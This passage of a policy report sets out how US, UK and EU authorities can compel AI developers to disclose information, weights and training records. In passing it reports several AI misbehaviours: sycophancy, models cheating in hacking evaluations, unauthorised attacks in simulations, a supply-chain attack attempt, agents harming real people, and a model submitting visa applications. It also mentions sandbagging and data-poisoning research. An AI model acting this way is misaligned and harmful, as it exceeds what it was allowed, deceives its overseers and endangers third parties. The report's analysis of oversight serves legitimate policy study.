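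The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, though the President has wide discretion to judge that. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, much as the FTC does. Unlike the FTC's statute, section 705 also makes wilful refusal a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prospect of prison more seriously.

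A company can ask for confidential treatment of information it hands over under the Defense Production Act. Officials then may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence, and an official who wilfully leaks it can be fined or imprisoned. This protects trade secrets, but it could also keep the findings from people harmed by a model.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses section 705 of the Defense Production Act to survey industries that matter to the military. Some surveys have covered more than factories and stockpiles. In 2011, Bloomberg reported that the department was requiring telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks and disclose security incidents.

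### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Companies had to keep the government informed about:

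- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total computing power.

Until Commerce set a permanent definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

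A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token, the word fragments that a model reads. About two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

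That is well under half the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 of them would take about 145 days to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million.

The threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. Outside estimates also put GPT-4o below it, so the sycophantic update of April 2025 would probably have fallen outside the reporting duty even if Trump had left the order in place. The red-team reports would not have helped much with sycophancy, because they concerned dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

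Section 4.2 required companies to report who had a model's weights, but not to hand over the weights. Officials could learn from a report that a developer had trained a model and kept it on a well-guarded server, but they did not receive a copy of the model to test.

### The first reports and the proposed rule

The administration began to require safety test results in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Companies had committed to certain categories of test, but the government had not yet set a common standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing different developers' results.

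The Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey in 2024. The government has not published the answers or said which companies replied. There is no public evidence that it received weights, checkpoints or datasets.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would make the reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations during the quarter or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the quarterly reports and follow-up questions.

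Most of the reporting topics came from Biden's order. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* lists development work, cybersecurity and red-team results. The bureau added a catch-all for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about national security risks.

The catch-all would have been the most useful part for tracing a model's failure to its training, because officials could have used it to ask about reward signals. It was also the part most open to legal challenge, because it had no obvious limit.

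The bureau expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, which noted that companies ignoring the rule would risk civil and criminal penalties. Public comments closed in October 2024. Trump revoked the order three months later, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the draft went no further. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks the order as defunct.

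### Industrial survey or AI regulation?

Republicans in Congress objected to Biden's use of the Act from early on, and in March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI". They complained that Biden had used a law meant for wartime shortages to regulate a new industry that Congress had chosen not to regulate. Neutral observers also saw the rule as regulation; Hinckley Allen, for example, described it as the executive branch acting "in absence of federal legislation".

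The complaint extends beyond AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence to turn the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. His main concern is subsidies, which cost taxpayers far more than requests for information do.

Commerce answered that it was studying an industry on which national defence increasingly depended. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security tied the reports to whether AI systems could withstand cyberattacks and resist misuse by foreign adversaries. It also placed the new reporting duty within its existing regulations on industrial surveys. The definition of national defence in the U.S. Code supports this argument because it includes protecting critical infrastructure. The 2011 telecommunications survey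 also supports it because that survey covered security as well as supply.

The case would probably depend on whether the reports served "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The government uses industrial surveys to learn what companies can produce, which it needs to know before it places priority orders or pays for new factories. A permanent duty to report safety tests looks more like supervision. A developer could add that *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. It could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance.

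Commerce had a good argument for asking about the theft of weights, since a stolen model could strengthen a foreign military. It also had a reasonable argument for asking about tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. Its catch-all request for information on safety and reliability was more doubtful, at least for models that neither the military nor critical infrastructure used. The Supreme Court's distrust of broad agency power applies only weakly to the rule, because requiring a handful of companies to answer questions is a modest burden. No court ruled on these issues while the order was in force.

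### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for a different purpose, to gain wider use of Anthropic's Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon might invoke the Act or label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would cut it off from military work. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, covers the Act's part in the dispute.

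Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain risk label, which a federal appeals court upheld on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Officials more often apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The Pentagon had acted under procurement law, so the outcome did not settle what the Defense Production Act allows.

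The threat rested on the power to demand supplies, mainly under Title I, rather than on section 705. Hegseth wanted to use Claude, not to investigate how Anthropic had trained it. A Title I order might in principle still reach the weights, because the Act defines "materials" to include products and related technical information. But Commerce's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms. Anthropic sells access to Claude but keeps the weights, and its usual terms include usage restrictions. Commerce can override those grounds for refusal, but doing so would have put the dispute in court. Even a successful order would have given the Pentagon a working model without the training data or reward records needed to explain its behaviour.

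### Will the Act survive December 2026?

Revoking Biden's order ended the reporting duty but left section 705 in force, so a president could issue a new order or Commerce could send a developer a survey. Commerce still surveys other industries. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom America attributes to the Act. There is no public record of a section 705 demand to an AI developer since the revocation. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary participation, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns participants to expect more probing questions about training data.

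As of 5 December 2026, the Act is due to expire in six days. Congress has always given it an end date, and in December 2025 moved that date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, which Congress passed on 1 September and which became law the next day, then moved it to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90–6 and 370–48.

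In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Those limits would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out. As of August, the bill had no counterpart in the Senate.

If the Act lapses, section 705 may remain in force, because it says its power lasts for two years after the rest of the Act expires, which would be until December 2028. But section 705 is also among the provisions that the expiry clause ends. A developer could argue that the two-year extension ends with it, and the government could reply that this reading would leave the extension with no effect. The government's reading seems better, though a developer facing a demand for its weights would challenge it.

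### The words that could reach weights

| Words in section 705 | What they could reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "information" | Answers about training data, reward signals and changes between versions | The developer writes the answers |
| "the keeping of such records" | An order to save checkpoints, training environments and logs | Officials must act before the developer deletes them |
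| "books, records, and other writings" | Training logs, internal test results and probably datasets | A developer could deny that weights are writings |
| "premises or property" | Weights, checkpoints and working reinforcement-learning environments on the developer's machines | Officials would probably need consent or a warrant to enter, and "inspection" may not include running tests |
| "sworn testimony" | Engineers' reasons for choosing a reward | Employees can refuse to incriminate themselves |

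The record-keeping power deserves more attention. The government could use it to order a developer to save its checkpoints before anything had gone wrong, without asking for a copy.

"Property" is the word most likely to cover the weights themselves. A developer would object that the clause on enforcing subpoenas mentions only testimony and documents. The government could instead rely on section 706, which lets a court order compliance with any provision of the Act.

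Section 705 also lets a company keep its records where they are if it supplies a sworn copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. For weights, a developer would probably prefer on-site testing, followed by a written account of the results that both sides agree on.

Officials would still have to connect the demand to national defence. If an AI agent that manages spare parts for the Air Force started reporting deliveries that never happened, the government could plausibly say it needed the weights and reward records to judge whether the developer can supply reliable software. No other agency would have this material. A similar demand concerning a chatbot that flatters teenagers would be much harder to justify under the Act.

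## Government testing institutes and access by consent, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models with developers' consent. The department can demand records under the Defense Production Act, but CAISI has no power to compel developers to provide anything. Its larger British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also depends on consent. Developers have let both institutes test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. There is no public record of a developer giving either institute the training data or reward records behind a model's failure.

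### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain founded its institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it powers over developers, and the government said at the outset that it was not a regulator. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

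The American institute began as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, after President Biden's order on AI. It remained in place after that order ended, and the Trump administration gave it its current name in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

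The public knows little about the exact terms. In its short announcement of the 2024 agreements, the American institute described access to models and joint research but did not mention training data. The memorandums that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding. AISI later announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Under a separate agreement from April 2024, the British and American institutes test models jointly and share access to them.

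Voluntary access came slowly at first. At Bletchley, leading developers had backed government testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed the British institute anything close to it. By the end of that year, the British and US institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

### What the testers receive

One of the best-documented tests began in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent's launch. OpenAI asked AISI to look for ways around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI reported that September that it had given the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that would answer harmful requests, and some internal safety policies. The testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations,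 and switch off individual safeguards. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

OpenAI gave AISI far more than a chat interface. Like the unmoderated test accounts that Chinese officials receive, this access could show whether a fault lay in the model or in its filters. But OpenAI did not list weights, checkpoints or training data among what it had shared, so AISI probably could not have traced a fault to the model's training.

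In November 2025 AISI published findings from its tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, two days after the model's release. It had tested the snapshot for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developer's intentions. A single snapshot, like a single training checkpoint, cannot show when in training a behaviour appeared.

The third example is a hacking evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that AISI published in spring 2026. It included benchmark tasks, attacks on simulated networks and an assessment of the model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model was among the strongest AISI had tested on hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. AISI concluded that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. For a test like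 this, the institute needs enough time running the model, but not a copy of its weights.

AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models. It can examine their internals as closely as it likes, but it can't examine their training data. It has compared the hacking abilities of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with those of closed models.

### The European Commission and Mythos

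In spring 2026 the European Commission, too, had to ask for access to a model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had restricted it to selected users because internal tests suggested that it could find exploitable software flaws on a large scale. AISI published an evaluation of Mythos in April, but the Commission was still negotiating access in May.

Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model. Anthropic had met officials four or five times without making a similar offer. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called those exchanges good but would not speculate on whether they would lead to access. Officials did not disclose how they would evaluate either company's model, or whether they would do so remotely or on the company's premises.

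Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos with the Commission, which had sought it for months, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand evaluations of such models and to fine companies that obstruct them. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, since holding out would have gained it only a few more weeks. But Anthropic also had a legitimate reason for caution, because giving more organisations access to a model that finds software flaws increases the risk of misuse.

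Access that depends on a developer's consent can be uneven. In this case, Britain and the EU both wanted to assess the same model, and the developer decided which went first.

### The White House's voluntary arrangements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government assess their most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had proposed between 14 and 90 days. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

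In August officials went through the testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a participating company has to provide more than a working copy of its model.

On 29 September, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four things each company should have:

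- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- a committee of independent board members who receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes problems

The accord does not give the government access to any evidence, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. An auditor might need training records to judge whether controls worked during training, but the published terms do not entitle the auditor to see them. The terms also do not specify how thorough an audit must be. An auditor could apparently satisfy them while taking most of the company's statements at face value, as Brundage and colleagues say auditors now typically do.

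Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord's text leaves open whether the steps could become law later. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the Biden White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". Those commitments did not specify who would do the auditing, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*.

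The 2026 accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

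Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in strict standards for it, but her question is reasonable because each company will hire the firm that assesses it.

The task force that agreed the deadlines has also told developers to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic test in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model submitted visa applications.

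The day after the accord, the FTC, which does have compulsory powers, announced that it would investigate AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action after the incidents.

### Should governments rely on consent?

Access by consent can lead to fixes very quickly. During the 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An FTC demand would have taken at least weeks. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government similarly credits the AI Security Institute with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use.

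A developer that fears punishment might also give testers the bare minimum, and few officials would know enough about its unreleased safeguards to ask for them by name. Cooperation lets the institutes' staff learn how the companies' systems work, which an agency that sends one subpoena every few years has less opportunity to do.

Security is also a good reason to leave the weights with the developer. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained action against real people and organisations. In October AISI described how it had tightened the security of its testing and what it still had to do. A government should be wary of collecting copies of frontier models if even its best-equipped testers are still fixing their own systems, although containing an agent is a different problem from protecting a file against thieves.

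The main objection to access by consent is that the developer decides what to share and when. If a company offers a model three days before launch, the institute can either accept that or get no access. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A developer can also withhold a model it uses only internally, or stop cooperating when a test goes badly.

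Institutes that depend on companies' goodwill might soften their findings to keep it. AISI has published findings unflattering to developers, which is some evidence against this. In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But outsiders can't see what AISI chose not to publish or decided not to ask for.

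Consent works best before release, when both sides want to find the flaws. Afterwards their interests diverge, because a company that has caused harm may face lawsuits and fines, and its reward records could be used against it. Companies also have a reason to hold back under American law, because one that voluntarily shows a government agency its lawyers' investigation of an accident usually loses the right to withhold it from people who are suing. Voluntary testing is therefore a poor way to establish why a model failed, though it is sensible for learning what a new one can do.

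### Has an institute examined training records after a failure?

The closest known case is AISI's investigation of an accident during its own test. One of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack by tampering with software that other people rely on. On 23 October 2026, AISI published an examination of why the model did this. Because AISI had run the test, it already had the logs that outside investigators often lack.

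With those logs and continued use of the model, AISI could change the instructions or surroundings and see whether the behaviour recurred, which could rule out some explanations. To find out whether training had rewarded this kind of recklessness, it would have needed Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments and reward records, but there is no public sign that it received them.

AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra have a similar limit. If a new model attacks more often than its predecessors under the same conditions, something probably changed between releases, but testers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the cause is the data, the rewards or the model's greater ability.

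There is also no public record of either institute examining OpenAI's reward signals after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. AISI published research on sycophancy a year later, but it was about how the wording of a user's message affects the model's reply.

AISI has staff who could use such records. In 2025 it studied, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, how documents planted in training data can corrupt a model. It has also studied whether filtering the training data of open-weight biological models makes them safer. AISI was also behind the sandbagging experiments by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which permission to train a model helped auditors. Outside government, the research groups METR and Redwood Research gained deep access to OpenAI in 2026, but they used it to test how the company monitors its agents.

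CAISI could in principle ask other parts of the Commerce Department to demand the records under section 705. But developers would then have reason to fear that anything they showed CAISI might lead to a subpoena, and they might stop offering it early access to their models.

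## Ofcom and other European regulators of chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has the compulsory powers that the AI Security Institute lacks. It can order a company to hand over information, run tests and let officials question its employees, and a company that defies it can face prosecution. But Parliament gave Ofcom these powers to make social media, search engines and pornography sites safer, and many chatbots don't fall into those categories. The main test so far is an investigation of X over its Grok chatbot, which Ofcom opened in January 2026 and has not finished.

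### What Ofcom can demand

Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send an information notice for "any information" it needs to carry out its online safety functions or to decide whether to use them. Ofcom doesn't have to suspect a breach, because those functions include research and writing codes of practice. It must state why it wants the information, and the demand must be proportionate to how it will use the information. Companies can withhold legally privileged material.

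Ofcom can also make a company "obtain or generate" information, which an authority with an ordinary American subpoena cannot do. It could therefore have a developer put the same thousand prompts to two versions of a model and report the results. If it gives a regulated service seven days' notice, it can watch remotely while the company runs a test Ofcom has specified, or while an algorithm operates on the live service. The state office in the refunds example had no clear right to use the developer's machines in these ways.

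The Act gives Ofcom several other ways to find out what happened inside a company:

| Power | What it could add to an investigation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-person report | An outside expert's account of, say, what changed between two versions of a model; the company pays and must help | Ofcom must be looking into a possible breach or the risk of one |
| Interview | Explanations from current and former employees of why they chose a reward or dropped a safeguard | Available only during an investigation |
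| Audit | Ofcom's own check on whether the company is complying | Covers only the company's duties under the Act |
| Entry and inspection | A visit to premises used to provide the service, without a warrant | Seven days' notice, and the relevant computers may be abroad |

Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the rules on visits and audits. Ofcom can also apply for a warrant, which can allow its staff to seize material. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* describes entry as reserved for exceptional cases.

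The power to require a skilled person's report may be the most useful of these for tracing a failure to training. Ofcom can appoint an expert who has compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which few of its own employees are likely to have done. The duty to help that expert extends to the company's former employees and to contractors who provided relevant services, which could include the firm that rated the model's answers.

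Self-incrimination is also less of an obstacle to Ofcom's interviews than it is in the United States. A court can fine an employee who refuses to answer Ofcom without a reasonable excuse, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against that employee, with exceptions such as a prosecution for lying to Ofcom. An engineer therefore has less reason to refuse to explain the design of a reward function.

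### The penalties for refusing

A regulated company that fails to comply with an information notice commits a crime, punishable by a fine, unless it can show that it could not reasonably have complied in time and has since done all it reasonably could. More serious offences, such as knowingly or recklessly giving Ofcom false information or deliberately destroying information it has asked for, are punishable by up to two years in prison. Encrypting the information to stop Ofcom understanding it is also a crime.

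Ofcom can hold individual managers responsible more directly than the FTC can. It can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for its reply. That manager also commits an offence if the company breaks these rules and the manager has not taken all reasonable steps to prevent it.

Ofcom can also impose civil fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its fines for withholding information have been much smaller. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. A leading AI developer would probably pay far more than £30,000 to keep its weights private.

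Companies abroad may ignore Ofcom. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer two information requests. 4chan had already challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court. Most of the leading AI developers are also American, but several have offices and many paying customers in Britain, so they have more to lose by defying Ofcom.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

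The Online Safety Act became law eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT, but the government had begun work on it years earlier, with social media in mind. It broadly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is not regulated at all if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

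Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore have different legal duties if only one of them searches the web. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of the chatbot's output may fall outside it. Images and videos that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally not covered unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how much the Online Safety Act leaves out. ChatGPT could already search the web, so Ofcom could probably have treated at least part of it as a search service. But the Act did not cover ChatGPT's praise for a user's terrible business plan in a private conversation where it hadn't searched for anything. Ofcom would therefore have struggled to explain why it needed OpenAI's reward records to do its job.

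### The 2026 power to close the gap

Parliament responded with section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law at the end of April. It lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to cover any internet service that can generate AI content. The regulations can give Ofcom the same powers to gather information from these services and penalise them as it has over social media. They can cover only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious.

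The section does not itself regulate any chatbot. In the House of Lords in March, Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendments included an offence of supplying a chatbot that had not been properly risk-assessed.

The government had to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of 2026 unless it had already put forward draft regulations. On 8 December the government instead opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027. It plans to lay regulations later that year. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation also covers tools that act on a user's behalf, so Ofcom could eventually regulate AI agents. Until the regulations take effect, the Online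 Safety Act does not cover a standalone chatbot that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its answers, unless it can produce pornography.

The regulations will also not cover harm that is legal. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that chatbots can produce dangerous but lawful material, such as encouragement to self-harm or suicide. That example is doubtful, because the government lists content that encourages suicide among the illegal material it wants to cover. But the wider point holds, because a chatbot that agrees with everything a depressed teenager believes about himself may do serious damage without encouraging him to do anything.

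### The Grok investigation

X, the social media platform, runs a version of xAI's Grok model as an account that users can address in public. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and reported three days later that X had told it about new measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

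A fix that fast was probably a change to the software around the model or to its instructions, since retraining and testing a model usually takes longer. Training may still have contributed to the problem. A model that readily generates images of strangers undressed may not have been trained enough on when to refuse, and a filter can hide that flaw without correcting it.

Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests in the week after it opened the case, and more followed. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled. This was black-box testing, so it could reveal little about Grok's training.

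The first published result concerned X's age checks rather than Grok's images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports evidence that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their users were adults could still see restricted pornography. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case for the time being, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not announced a provisional decision against X by then, and promised another update before the end of the year.

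Ofcom has described the evidence it gathered as extensive, but it has not published its requests or X's answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked about Grok's training. It may not need that information, because X's duties are to assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate measures against them and remove them quickly. X could have failed at all three whether the images resulted from Grok's training or from a missing filter.

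The case also exposed the gap in the Act. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how xAI's standalone Grok service created illegal images. It was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks, and was considering a narrower case about whether the service checked users' ages before showing them pornography.

### Could a notice reach training data or weights?

The Act defines "information" only as including documents. The definition doesn't mention weights, checkpoints or datasets, but it is so open that a developer would have little basis for arguing that they are excluded. The hardest provision for Ofcom is section 102, which covers information that a company has not recorded in legible form. The company must produce a copy that people can read or can readily make readable. A developer might argue that no such copy of a model exists, because nobody could understand a printout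 of several hundred billion numbers.

Ofcom could reply that the Act requires legibility, not an explanation. A computer can display each weight as a number, and Ofcom can also require the person who produces a document to explain it. Ofcom probably has the better argument. Training data that consists of text and pictures doesn't raise this difficulty.

A notice must relate to one of Ofcom's online safety functions, but not necessarily to a duty owed by the company receiving it. Section 100 also lets Ofcom send notices to any third party that appears to have information it needs. Ofcom could therefore ask xAI about the model behind X's Grok account, even though it cannot investigate most of what xAI's own app produces. It could also question a developer that had licensed its model to a small dating app.

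Ofcom's notices are weaker when sent to anyone other than the provider of a regulated service. The criminal offences for ignoring a notice or destroying evidence apply only when Ofcom sends the notice to the provider and it relates to that service. Ofcom also can't use its power to watch tests remotely on anyone else. If a platform licenses its model from another company, the company that holds the training records may face no prosecution for withholding them.

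If Ofcom wanted to know why Grok so readily complied with requests to undress people in images, it could easily justify asking X for the system prompt, the filter settings and the logs of the requests and images. It could ask xAI for the examples used to train Grok to refuse sexual requests, and for reward records showing how refusals had scored. Those would show whether training had discouraged or rewarded this behaviour. Ofcom could also reasonably ask xAI to search its training images for known child abuse material.

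A demand for every training image or a copy of the weights would be much harder to defend as proportionate. xAI would point out that Ofcom could have it run the same prompts with the filters on and off. To justify either demand, Ofcom would need a question that such tests could not answer, such as when in training the behaviour appeared. Even then, Ofcom would do better to appoint a skilled person to examine the checkpoints on xAI's own computers than to demand copies. No public account describes Ofcom demanding a model's weights or a full training dataset, so neither side has had to make these arguments.

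Another weakness is that the offence of destroying evidence covers only what a notice already requires, so a developer that deletes old checkpoints before Ofcom writes to it does not commit that offence. When a child dies, Ofcom can act sooner by ordering companies to retain information about how the child used their services. To help Ofcom send these orders quickly, the Crime and Policing Act will require coroners in England and Wales to tell it about most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 within five working days. That duty had not taken effect when the Act passed. Such an order would save the child's conversations, but probably not the version of the model that took part in them.

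### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities can investigate a standalone chatbot because their powers depend on the use of personal data, not the type of service. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work, audit the company, and gain access to all personal data and to the company's premises and equipment. National law sets the procedure for entering premises. An authority can fine a company that refuses access up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

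Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so almost every large training dataset contains some. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, and on 3 February 2026 its Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation of both X and xAI. According to Ofcom, that investigation covers Grok's development and deployment, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It therefore covers xAI and the development of Grok, which Ofcom has the most trouble reaching. Neither authority is publicly known to have obtained the full training data.

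The law is less settled on whether weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should judge case by case how likely somebody is to extract people's data from it. An authority could use that advice to justify testing a model, and perhaps examining its weights. It can also demand information other than personal data if it needs it for its work, so it may not have to decide first whether the weights are personal data.

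However, these authorities ask whether a company used people's data lawfully. The thumbs-up clicks that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic came from people with accounts, so an authority could plausibly have asked OpenAI how it used the clicks. If OpenAI had used them lawfully, the authority would have had little reason to work out how much flattery they had caused.

### The Digital Services Act

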